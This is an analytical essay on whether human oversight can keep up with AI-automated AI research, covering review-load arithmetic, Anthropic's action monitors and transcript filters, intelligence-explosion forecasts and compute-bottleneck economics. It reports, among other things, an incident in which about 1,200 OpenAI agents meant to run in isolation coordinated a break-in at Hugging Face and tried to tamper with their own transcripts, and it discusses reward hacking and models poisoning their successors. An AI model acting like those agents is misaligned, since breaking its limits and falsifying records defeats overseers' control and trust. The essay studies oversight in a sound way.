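# Arguments that human oversight of automated AI research can keep pace

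## What automated AI research is and what overseeing it requires

Automated AI research is AI research and engineering done largely by AI systems, with or without a person directing them. It includes writing the code that trains a new model, running experiments, reading the results and, in its most automated form, deciding what to try next. The large AI developers already give a good part of this work to their own models and plan to give them more. If the resulting models are better at building models and then do more of the building, the process becomes recursive self-improvement.

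Human oversight of automated AI research is people's ability to understand what the research produces, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. Many people expect oversight to fall behind because machines can produce work faster than people can read it. Others think it can keep pace, and they rely on four arguments: scarce computing power and slow experiments limit the speed of research; people can test a result without retracing how an AI system reached it; AI tools make reviewers more productive; and a developer can hold research at set points until somebody has checked it. Whether these arguments succeed is a separate question from whether AI progress speeds up, since reviewers could keep up with fast progress or fail to check slow progress.

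### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Work on one starts with researchers' ideas about what might improve it, such as different training data or a change in how the model learns. Trying every idea at full size would cost far too much, so researchers first test each one in a small experiment. The ideas that do well go into a large training run, which can last months. The developer then evaluates the new model's capabilities, checks it for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, uses it inside the company, and eventually releases it.

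Internal use matters a lot here because it is how a new model starts working on its successor, though outsiders easily overlook it. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the think tank RAND, that AI systems doing research inside a lab have insider-level access to its most sensitive code, data and models. Anyone who compromised such a system could subtly influence the models that come after it.

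Each pass through this cycle consists of many smaller tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, listed them because O*NET, the standard catalogue of American occupations, describes research work too vaguely to be useful. One O*NET entry for computer scientists, for example, is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch's list has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and evaluations, analysing the results, and communicating the findings.

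AI systems do much more of the work in some phases than in others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses Epoch's categories to sort the output of the company's coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps. Between January and August 2026, the agents' output grew in every category. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category at the start and kept growing, while technical help and the monitoring of training runs also rose noticeably. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output.

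This pattern makes sense if Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay from early 2026, is right that much AI research comes down to software engineering, such as finding optimisations, setting up experiments and building interfaces. The agents are best at coding, and they are also very good at running experiments towards a goal someone else has set. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test in which a model must make the training code for a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic concedes that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison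 with the human is more informative than the 52-fold figure itself.

Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when the human researcher had gone on a detour, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the human could have done better. On 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time.

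### How much of the work AI systems do

The best-known figure is Anthropic's estimate that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic thinks this is conservative, because its method misses some of Claude's code and the remaining lines include some generated automatically by ordinary software. But the figure doesn't measure how much of the thinking Claude did, since an engineer may have decided exactly what each of those lines should do and then read every one.

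Anthropic's newer measure comes closer to showing who directs the work. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is AL4 on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4, the system completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, the system "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above.

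Nothing Anthropic measured has reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at this level the system would spot a problem, work out what to do about it, build and test a solution, and deploy it, all without anyone's involvement. Mint adds that Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. For oversight, the 26% matters more than the 80%, because a person supervising at AL4 may see little besides the request and the finished product, while someone directing a task closely sees the steps as they happen.

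In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labour. Before June, its agents ran for less total time than its people worked.

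The intern still needs a lot of help. Over the preceding six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI used an automatic classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and it left out those with an uncertain outcome. Excluding them is reasonable when computing a success rate, but they are presumably the tasks a reviewer would find hardest to judge. OpenAI's staff still set the priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company aims to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028.

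The companies reported all of these numbers about themselves. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 and found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted earlier research showing that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. The code share and the 26% are better evidence because they rest on records rather than recollections, but Anthropic still chose what to count. It plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor key metrics.

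Sarma and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also find that the frontier labs do not report systematically on how much of their research they have automated or how far their models' improvement traces to AI-generated ideas, so undisclosed systems could be more autonomous. Still, the first finding fits what Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a workshop that the Georgetown University research centre held in July 2025, says the use of AI in research can be seen either as a sign that full automation is coming or as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The 2026 figures are hard to reconcile with the second view, but they do not settle whether full automation is near.

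### What counts as oversight, and when there is too little of it

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as the extent to which someone understands the process and exercises informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. Both understanding and control are necessary, so a manager who can halt a training run but has no idea what is happening in it lacks oversight, as does an expert who fully understands the run but has no authority to stop it.

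They then distinguish three quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise, staff hours and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is how much actually takes place. They define the oversight gap as demand minus oversight achieved, rather than demand minus capacity, since a company may have all the reviewers it needs and still skip the review because of the cost or through negligence. So even a correct argument that there is enough capacity for oversight to keep pace doesn't show that the gap will close.

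Automation could narrow the gap by giving researchers more time for checking while agents write the code and run the experiments. Agents also leave logs and written reasoning, which makes their work easier to audit than a human colleague's, and a company can monitor them more continuously than any human employee would accept. Automated research might produce better oversight tools, and more capable systems might make fewer mistakes than people do, leaving fewer to catch.

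There are also reasons to expect the gap to widen. Automated researchers work faster and produce more experiments, code and decisions to review. Their results may be harder to follow, perhaps because they use unfamiliar mathematics, and their errors may be harder to notice. They may also make more errors than people, including through reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the codebase that comes from working in it every day. If progress speeds up, each decision also matters more, because the next model could be a much bigger jump than the last.

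Chan and colleagues do not say which set of reasons is stronger, and they probably couldn't, since several of the reasons depend on what companies choose to do. For example, a company could spend the hours that automation frees on review, or on making models more capable, which would further increase the demand for oversight. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for finding out. The one most directly relevant to the gap is a retrospective count of AI-generated outputs that turned out to have defects, broken down by how closely people had checked them. They rate it among the most laborious to collect.

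### The review-load and timing conditions

A simple piece of arithmetic shows what keeping up would take. The following is an illustration, with invented numbers. Call the reviewer hours needed to check a period's consequential changes the review load. Review keeps up only if

*changes per week × reviewer hours per change ≤ reviewer hours available per week.*

Suppose a lab makes 400 consequential changes a week and each takes three hours to check properly. Checking them all takes 1,200 hours, which is all the time that 40 reviewers have if each can spend 30 hours a week on the job. If the number of changes doubles to 800 and the staff stays the same, the reviewers can spend an hour and a half on each change, or they can check 400 properly and leave 400 unread. The lab could also hire another 40 reviewers, if it could find them, but it would have to double their number again the next time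 the changes doubled.

The condition already constrains work in some places. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck as the volume of code has grown. Whether this weakens oversight depends on what happens to the code awaiting review. If nothing merges until somebody has read it, research slows to the speed of review and the oversight gap stays closed. If the company merges code unread, research outpaces review and the gap opens. Anthropic's report of a bottleneck therefore implies that review is still holding back some of its code.

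Much also depends on which changes count as consequential. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and nobody could read everything they did. According to Raj, an automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed that month. Another system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reach a human.

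If each transcript takes three hours to review (the same invented figure as before), 50 transcripts would occupy five reviewers, and all 100,000 would occupy 10,000. Filtering therefore makes the human workload trivial, but it leaves almost all of the judging to the filter. Human oversight of the research is then only as good as the filter's choice of which one in 2,000 transcripts people read.

Reviewers also have to finish the work in time. In the example with 800 changes, suppose the reviewers don't rush and take the changes in order, 400 a week. The backlog grows by 400 a week, so a change submitted after ten weeks waits another ten for review. If that change contains an error, the lab may already have used it to train a new model by then.

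Somebody must therefore find and correct an error before it enters the next model. An error can enter through flawed training data, through grading code that rewards the wrong behaviour, or through a flaw in the current model, which may be writing the code and data for its successor. Anthropic worries that the rare cases of misalignment in today's models, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. Once an error has entered the next model, correcting it means finding it in several places, possibly with the help of a model that has inherited it.

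Whether the condition holds depends on the time from one model to the next and the time it takes to notice and fix an error. The time between an error and the developer noticing it is the detection lag. Suppose that a lab starts training a new model every 26 weeks, that errors arise evenly over that time, and that each takes six weeks to find and fix. Errors from the last six weeks, about 23% of the total, will not be fixed before the next model starts training. If the reviewers work at the same speed but the lab starts a new model every 13 weeks, that share rises to about 46%. If the lab starts one every six weeks, none of the errors are fixed in time.

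It is unclear how short the real interval could become. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) identifies two main obstacles to runaway progress, which are training runs that can take months and limited computing power for experiments. It argues that more efficient algorithms could shorten the runs. According to Anthropic, the length of software task that AI systems can complete on METR's measure now doubles about every four months, down from seven. The detection lag is not zero, since OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had already compromised its research infrastructure.

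The four arguments concern different parts of this arithmetic. If computing power and experiments limit the speed of research, the number of changes per week stops climbing and the interval between models stays long. If people can test results, each change takes fewer hours to review, because running a test is quicker than retracing the work, and people may find errors sooner. AI tools also cut the hours of review each change needs, and they can shorten the detection lag by monitoring work that no person has time to watch. Gates leave the amount of reading the same but move the deadline, because neither the 400 unread changes nor the next model can go ahead until somebody has read the changes.

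## The case that human oversight will be outpaced

The four arguments all answer one worry, which is that automated AI research will run ahead of the people responsible for checking it. The podcast episode 80,000 Hours' *AI is now building AI twice as fast* has a short version. Each new model does more of the research, so the next one arrives sooner, and every round leaves less time to verify that a model is safe before it helps build its successor. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

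1. AI systems can do AI research much faster than people can.
2. Human review does not grow at the same rate.
3. Errors that nobody detects pass into successor models.
4. Competition punishes any developer that waits for review to catch up.

If all four are true, the oversight gap grows with each model until people can no longer find and fix errors before the next model inherits them.

In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought says he thinks the top researchers behind today's biggest innovations may number only in the double digits, whereas a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI system that matched them. The company can't copy its human reviewers, so the research could outpace their review. The article adds that whichever company automates first stands to gain a decisive advantage, so all of them have a strong incentive to remove people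 from the process.

The conclusion depends on every premise. If AI systems worked at human speed, reviewers would have roughly the same job they have today. If review sped up along with research, reviewers could keep pace. If errors did not carry over from one model to the next, a late reviewer could still end the problem by fixing the current model. (A single model could do irreversible harm, but that is a different danger from a gap that grows with each generation.) And if waiting had no downside, a developer with a backlog would stop until reviewers had cleared it.

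Each of the four arguments is an objection to one premise. The argument from compute and experiments is that research cannot go much faster for long. The argument from testing is that errors need not go undetected, because a test can expose a bad result that nobody has had time to read. The argument from AI tools is that review need not lag behind research. The argument from gates is that developers can accept a delay, either because it harms them less than they fear or because a rule makes their rivals wait too.

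Any one of these arguments would be enough if it succeeded fully, but partial success may not let oversight keep pace. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that automation raises the number of consequential changes tenfold and AI tools cut the time for reviewing each one to a fifth. The review load would still double. If scarce computing power limited the increase to fivefold, the same tools would keep the load unchanged.

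Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, said in an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours that until people have a set-up that lets them rely on AI systems' outputs, they can either check everything and slow progress, or skip the checking and give the systems the power to take over.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra (November 2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI research is already much faster and may soon be faster still. She starts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they used to, mostly because of AI. She then asks how much AI must be speeding up the researchers to produce that result.

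Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that get more out of the same computing power. Cotra calls these methods compute multipliers. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, progress on the multipliers has to more than double for the overall pace to double. If compute and multipliers each used to supply one unit of progress a year, doubling the total means four units a year. Compute still supplies one, so the multipliers must supply three. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times the old pace, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

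Finding a multiplier takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics that multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power. She gives labour and experiment compute, the computing power for trying out ideas, equal weight:

*pace of finding multipliers ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)*

If AI speeds up only the labour, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. So researchers must be getting between four and nine times as much done.

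That range covers only the start of the acceleration. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, and the human workforce still grows at its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold progress at double speed. Cotra estimates that, after several months of this, the necessary speedup today is about tenfold. By this she means that each researcher would work ten times as fast, which would achieve more than a staff ten times the size because large teams waste effort. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold, which is consistent with her estimate, although METR found in its earlier review that such self-reports are hard to calibrate.

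The forecast also assumes that the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up researchers more and faster researchers building better models sooner. Under that assumption, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year. But the earlier steps don't show that the acceleration compounds. Cotra herself says ideas get harder to find, so progress accelerates further only if each new model speeds researchers up by more than the growing difficulty of the research slows them down.

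The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that, however large the improvements become, growth cannot become infinite within a finite period unless the time between generations of AI shrinks towards zero. Growth far short of infinite could still overwhelm reviewers, but the time between generations is also the time they have to find errors. If it stays at 26 weeks, they have 26 weeks to check each generation, even as the improvements get bigger.

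Cotra concedes that she did not work on METR's report or see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from it, and that a labour speedup well above or below tenfold is plausible. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), she thinks the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Other forecasters have reached similar conclusions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect that, barring a deliberate slowdown, at some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Their forecast adds little independent support, because they changed it in response to the same METR report.

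Cotra describes AI as letting people think, read and type ten times faster. Even if she is right about speed, that doesn't show that review falls behind, because reviewers would keep up if AI sped them up as much. But the bottleneck in code review at Anthropic suggests that AI has sped up writing code there more than checking it.

### Decades of decisions in a few years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) extend the argument about human speed from code reviewers to governments and other institutions. They expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of running them about tenfold, so the number of AI researchers the world could run at a given level of ability would grow about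 25-fold a year. Once their combined effort rivals that of human researchers, total research effort would start to grow far faster than it ever has.

One thought experiment compresses the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led the government to take a very different and much riskier course.

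MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about what they call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but people still think, talk and learn at their old speed, and many institutions keep their old schedules. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. They compare asymmetric acceleration to a century with the usual amount of technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They accept that AI advisers might help significantly, but argue that some decisions will have to be made before anyone has a superintelligent adviser they can trust, and that some solutions, such as reforming slow institutions, are feasible only if people start on them beforehand.

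Kennedy couldn't put off his decision in the missile crisis, because events would have moved on without him, whereas an AI developer can choose to delay training its next model. So the analogy to AI research depends heavily on the premise about competition, since it holds only if rival companies or states take that choice away.

### How AI researchers see it

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 20 of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at a frontier AI company, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each.

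That share probably overstates concern across the field. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited (14%) agreed to talk, and they found ten of the 25 through recommendations and professional contacts, including some from a training programme for AI safety researchers. The 20 also did not all endorse the outpacing argument. The most common worries were the concentration of power and progress accelerating in secret, and someone could have either worry and still think that a company's own reviewers will keep up.

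One professor did come close to making the full argument, saying that once AI systems run complete research cycles, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will try by all means to remove the humans. Seventeen participants described a similar path to that stage, from coding assistants to systems that handle parts of a project and then to autonomous researchers.

Participants disagreed about what happens afterwards and how soon. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the frontier companies. Participants also split over whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response from developers or governments if crossed, though almost all favoured more transparency. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models able to do AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public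 release, and six gave mixed answers. Those who expected internal use were more likely to worry about oversight and the lack of outside scrutiny. These views predate the rapid automation of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

### The September 2026 paper

A year later, 22 researchers set out the danger in a joint paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark, whose companies are automating AI R&D. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

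Much of the case depends on *r*, the returns to research effort, which measures whether a growing AI workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of research once AI does all of the work. Progress keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average across these areas, assume no shortage of compute or data, and calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about a year and a half. Reviewers still working at today's pace would then have about five weeks to check as much progress as now takes a year.

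Chan and colleagues rightly hedge this claim heavily. For two of the three areas, the 90% interval around *r* extends below 1. The historical data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. Evidence on whether compute would hold progress back is mixed, and there is no direct evidence on how much slow steps such as long training runs would do so. Chan and colleagues think automation has not yet raised productivity enough to trigger an explosion, though they believe it is getting close. They claim only that a coherent path to one exists and fits the evidence so far.

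Chan and colleagues' paper treats loss of oversight as a separate risk. People may lose expertise as they do less of the research. The paper also raises the concerns that nobody yet knows how to use AI systems reliably as overseers and that recent models have become harder to oversee. Misaligned systems could also "poison" the development of their successors. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from GovAI, the research institute where Chan works, warns that people may have "little to no oversight" of the process.

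These claims are about what could happen, and the evidence for them is uneven. The main incident the paper describes is the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated a break-in and then tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The attack shows that agents can act outside their intended limits, but it is not an example of an error passing from one model into the next. The premise about inheritance therefore rests more on reasoning about how developers build models than on any recorded case.

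Chan and colleagues ask policymakers to consider requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research and how they oversee it, and placing outside auditors in some companies. They also suggest limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period, developing tools to verify that rivals keep to an agreement, and having the option to pause particular research workloads in data centres. Governments would have to prepare these measures in advance, because an explosion in AI capabilities would outpace normal policymaking. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

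Several of these proposals make sense mainly if competition stops companies from slowing down on their own. Pachocki seems less sure that competition has this effect. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026), he wrote that month that he expects AI labs to slow development voluntarily for safety reasons.

### Fast progress and the loss of correction

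The claim that AI progress will become very fast does not imply that people will lose the ability to correct it, or vice versa, though people often conflate the two. For example, Chan and colleagues think that cybersecurity defences could keep pace with fast progress, because attack and defence are both largely digital and could move at the speed of AI systems.

People could also lose the ability to correct AI research even if it did not accelerate. A flaw in the code that grades a model's answers could survive for several generations because nobody looked for it. Transformer raises the possibility that AI systems will produce designs people cannot follow, or communicate with one another in code that people cannot read. More time would help only if somebody could work out what the designs or messages meant. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible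 loss of control, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Someone could accept that warning and still doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming.

Faster AI progress makes mistakes harder to correct when the work of correcting them does not speed up too. Ord says AI capabilities might outpace technical safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond. A threefold acceleration in which none of these sped up could be worse for oversight than a tenfold one in which they all kept pace.

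The two claims also call for different evidence. CSET found no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau, and thought that new data might not settle this, because each side starts from different assumptions about how AI research works. It is easier to investigate whether people can still correct the research. A developer can plant known errors in its pipeline and record how many its reviewers catch, and how quickly, without first settling whether an intelligence explosion is coming.

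## The argument that compute and experiments limit the speed of research

The argument from compute and experiments is that automated research cannot get far ahead of human research for long. Machine learning researchers usually can't tell whether an idea works until they train a model with it, and training takes computing power. A company can add AI researchers quickly, but they all have to share the same chips, so past some point most of them would be waiting to run their experiments.

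Automated researchers could use the time they spend waiting for compute to design better experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, presents the sceptic's answer before rejecting the argument. The sceptic argues that researchers can remove only so much waste from an experiment and that ideas get harder to find. Each new idea then takes more experiments than the last, so with a fixed stock of chips, progress eventually slows.

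Epoch AI's researchers have argued several times that compute and experiments limit the speed of research. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* concedes that its calculation of runaway progress assumes that thinking alone makes AI more efficient, when in practice experiments probably matter a lot too. According to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett also expect better algorithms to depend heavily on accompanying increases in compute and data. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes furthest and treats experiment compute as the only input to better algorithms, which means that a million extra researchers would add nothing. It adopts this assumption mainly because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, so its forecasts can't count as evidence that the assumption is true.

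By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, AI labour grows about 25-fold a year, while compute grows 2.5-fold. Chan and colleagues argue that labour grows faster because a company can put a better model to work almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The disagreement is about how much the extra labour can achieve with the available chips.

### A formula for the ceiling

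Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other, the constant-elasticity production function. Applied to AI research, it is

*Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

*Y* is the pace at which AI software improves, *K* is experiment compute, and *L* is the labour of human and AI researchers. The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and *ρ* sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), instead of *ρ*. When *ρ* is 0, *σ* is 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas model that Cotra used. When *ρ* is negative, compute and labour are complements, and if one stays fixed, increasing the other can raise the pace only up to a limit.

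Suppose compute, labour and pace all equal 1 today, the weights are equal (*α* = 0.5), and *ρ* is −0.2. If labour grows tenfold and compute stays the same, 10 to the power −0.2 is about 0.63, the average of 1 and 0.63 is about 0.82, and raising that average to the power −5 makes research about 2.8 times as fast. A hundred times the labour makes it about 6 times as fast. As labour grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and the pace approaches 0.5 to the power −5, so even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could not make research more than 32 times as fast as it is today.

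The ceiling is extremely sensitive to *ρ*:

| *ρ* | Elasticity *σ* | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | about 1,000 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | about 6 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |

With ten times the labour, though, it hardly matters which row is right.

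In a passage that Davidson quotes, Epoch's researchers use an estimate from a study of American manufacturing, which puts the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. That corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. They conclude that a software-only feedback loop would die out before it made AI ten times as efficient, but admit that nobody had a good estimate for AI research itself. As Davidson understands it, economists' estimates of *ρ* range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings between about 2 and 100.

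Davidson has several objections to applying these factory estimates to AI research. Economists typically estimate *ρ* from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but automated research could change that ratio by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The estimates also cover only the effect of having more workers, while automated researchers may become smarter and faster too. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that a lab would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one.

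Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 0. One explanation, from the economist Charles Jones, is that a sudden influx of workers at first has too little equipment, and firms later invent ways of working that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. A manufacturer might need years to do that, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

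These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing number, but they don't establish a better one. Davidson's own range for *ρ*, −0.2 to 0, is based mostly on his judgement of which ceilings are plausible. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He acknowledges that anyone who doesn't share that intuition can keep the lower ceiling.

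### What the formula assumes about today

Setting everything to 1 with equal weights also assumes that compute and labour are about equally scarce at the moment, and the result depends on this assumption. If a lab had a modern data centre and a single slow researcher, the same formula, with *ρ* at −0.4, would imply that no amount of hiring could ever make the lab more than six times as fast. That would be absurd, since real labs with the same chips and thousands of staff are far more than six times as fast as one researcher.

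The best answer is that equal weights would be wrong for that lab, because its chips would sit idle and only labour would be scarce. Today's labs pay top researchers enormous salaries and also buy every chip they can get, which suggests that both inputs are scarce. But that doesn't show that the weights are equal, and the ceiling depends heavily on the weights. With *ρ* at −0.2, the ceiling is 32 if the weights are equal, about 8 if compute has two thirds of the weight, and 243 if compute has one third.

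*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imagined AI companies. NormalCorp is an ordinary company, SlowCorp has much slower and less able staff, and AutomatedCorp has 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human and 50 times as fast. The paper argues that if SlowCorp would make drastically slower progress than NormalCorp, then AutomatedCorp should speed progress up by about as much, to at least ten and perhaps twenty times NormalCorp's pace.

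I don't think the symmetry holds, and the formula shows why.

With *ρ* at −0.5, cutting labour to a hundredth makes research 30 times slower, while multiplying it by a hundred makes research only 3.3 times faster. Someone can therefore believe both that SlowCorp would make very little progress and that AutomatedCorp would speed up less than hoped. But they must also believe that today's labs happen to be right at the point where extra labour stops helping much, which would be quite a coincidence.

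The simple version of the formula also fits poorly with history. Since the early 2010s, compute for AI experiments has grown by many more orders of magnitude than the research workforce has. If the two were strong complements, labs should by now have far more compute than their researchers can use, and labs don't think they do. A defender can reply that experiments have also become larger, so the relevant measure is how many experiments of a useful size a lab can run.

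### What four laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Their method relies on the idea that a firm trying to keep its costs down will adjust its mix of compute and staff when prices change:

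*ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant*

Here *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. Suppose the price of compute halves and wages stay the same. If *σ* is 1, the firm doubles its compute per employee and splits its budget as before. If *σ* is higher, it shifts its budget towards compute. If *σ* is close to 0, it barely changes its compute per employee, because extra compute is of little use without extra people.

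On this version, Whitfill and Wu estimate *σ* at 2.58. At that value, halving the price of compute would lead a firm to use about six times as much of it per employee. Labour and compute would be easy substitutes, so a limited supply of compute would not put a ceiling on the speed of research.

The other version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a firm can run. This is the firm's research compute divided by the compute for its largest training runs, multiplied by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. Elasticity cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

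The two results conflict because they use different prices, which moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it were a good substitute for staff. But frontier models grew so quickly that a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Since labs spent a growing share of their money on compute even as experiments became more expensive, they presumably can't replace those experiments with more staff.

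For runaway progress, a lot depends on which version is right. Whitfill and Wu describe the improvement of algorithms as

*rate of improvement = θA^φF^λ*

where *A* is the quality of existing algorithms, *F* is the research effort that compute and labour produce together, *θ* is a scaling factor, *φ* captures whether past discoveries make new ones easier, and *λ* is a penalty for researchers working in parallel. If *σ* is above 1, growth becomes explosive when *φ* + *λ* exceeds 1, which they consider possible. If *σ* is below 1, fixed compute caps *F*, and *φ* alone has to exceed 1. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI help, so they find it fairly implausible.

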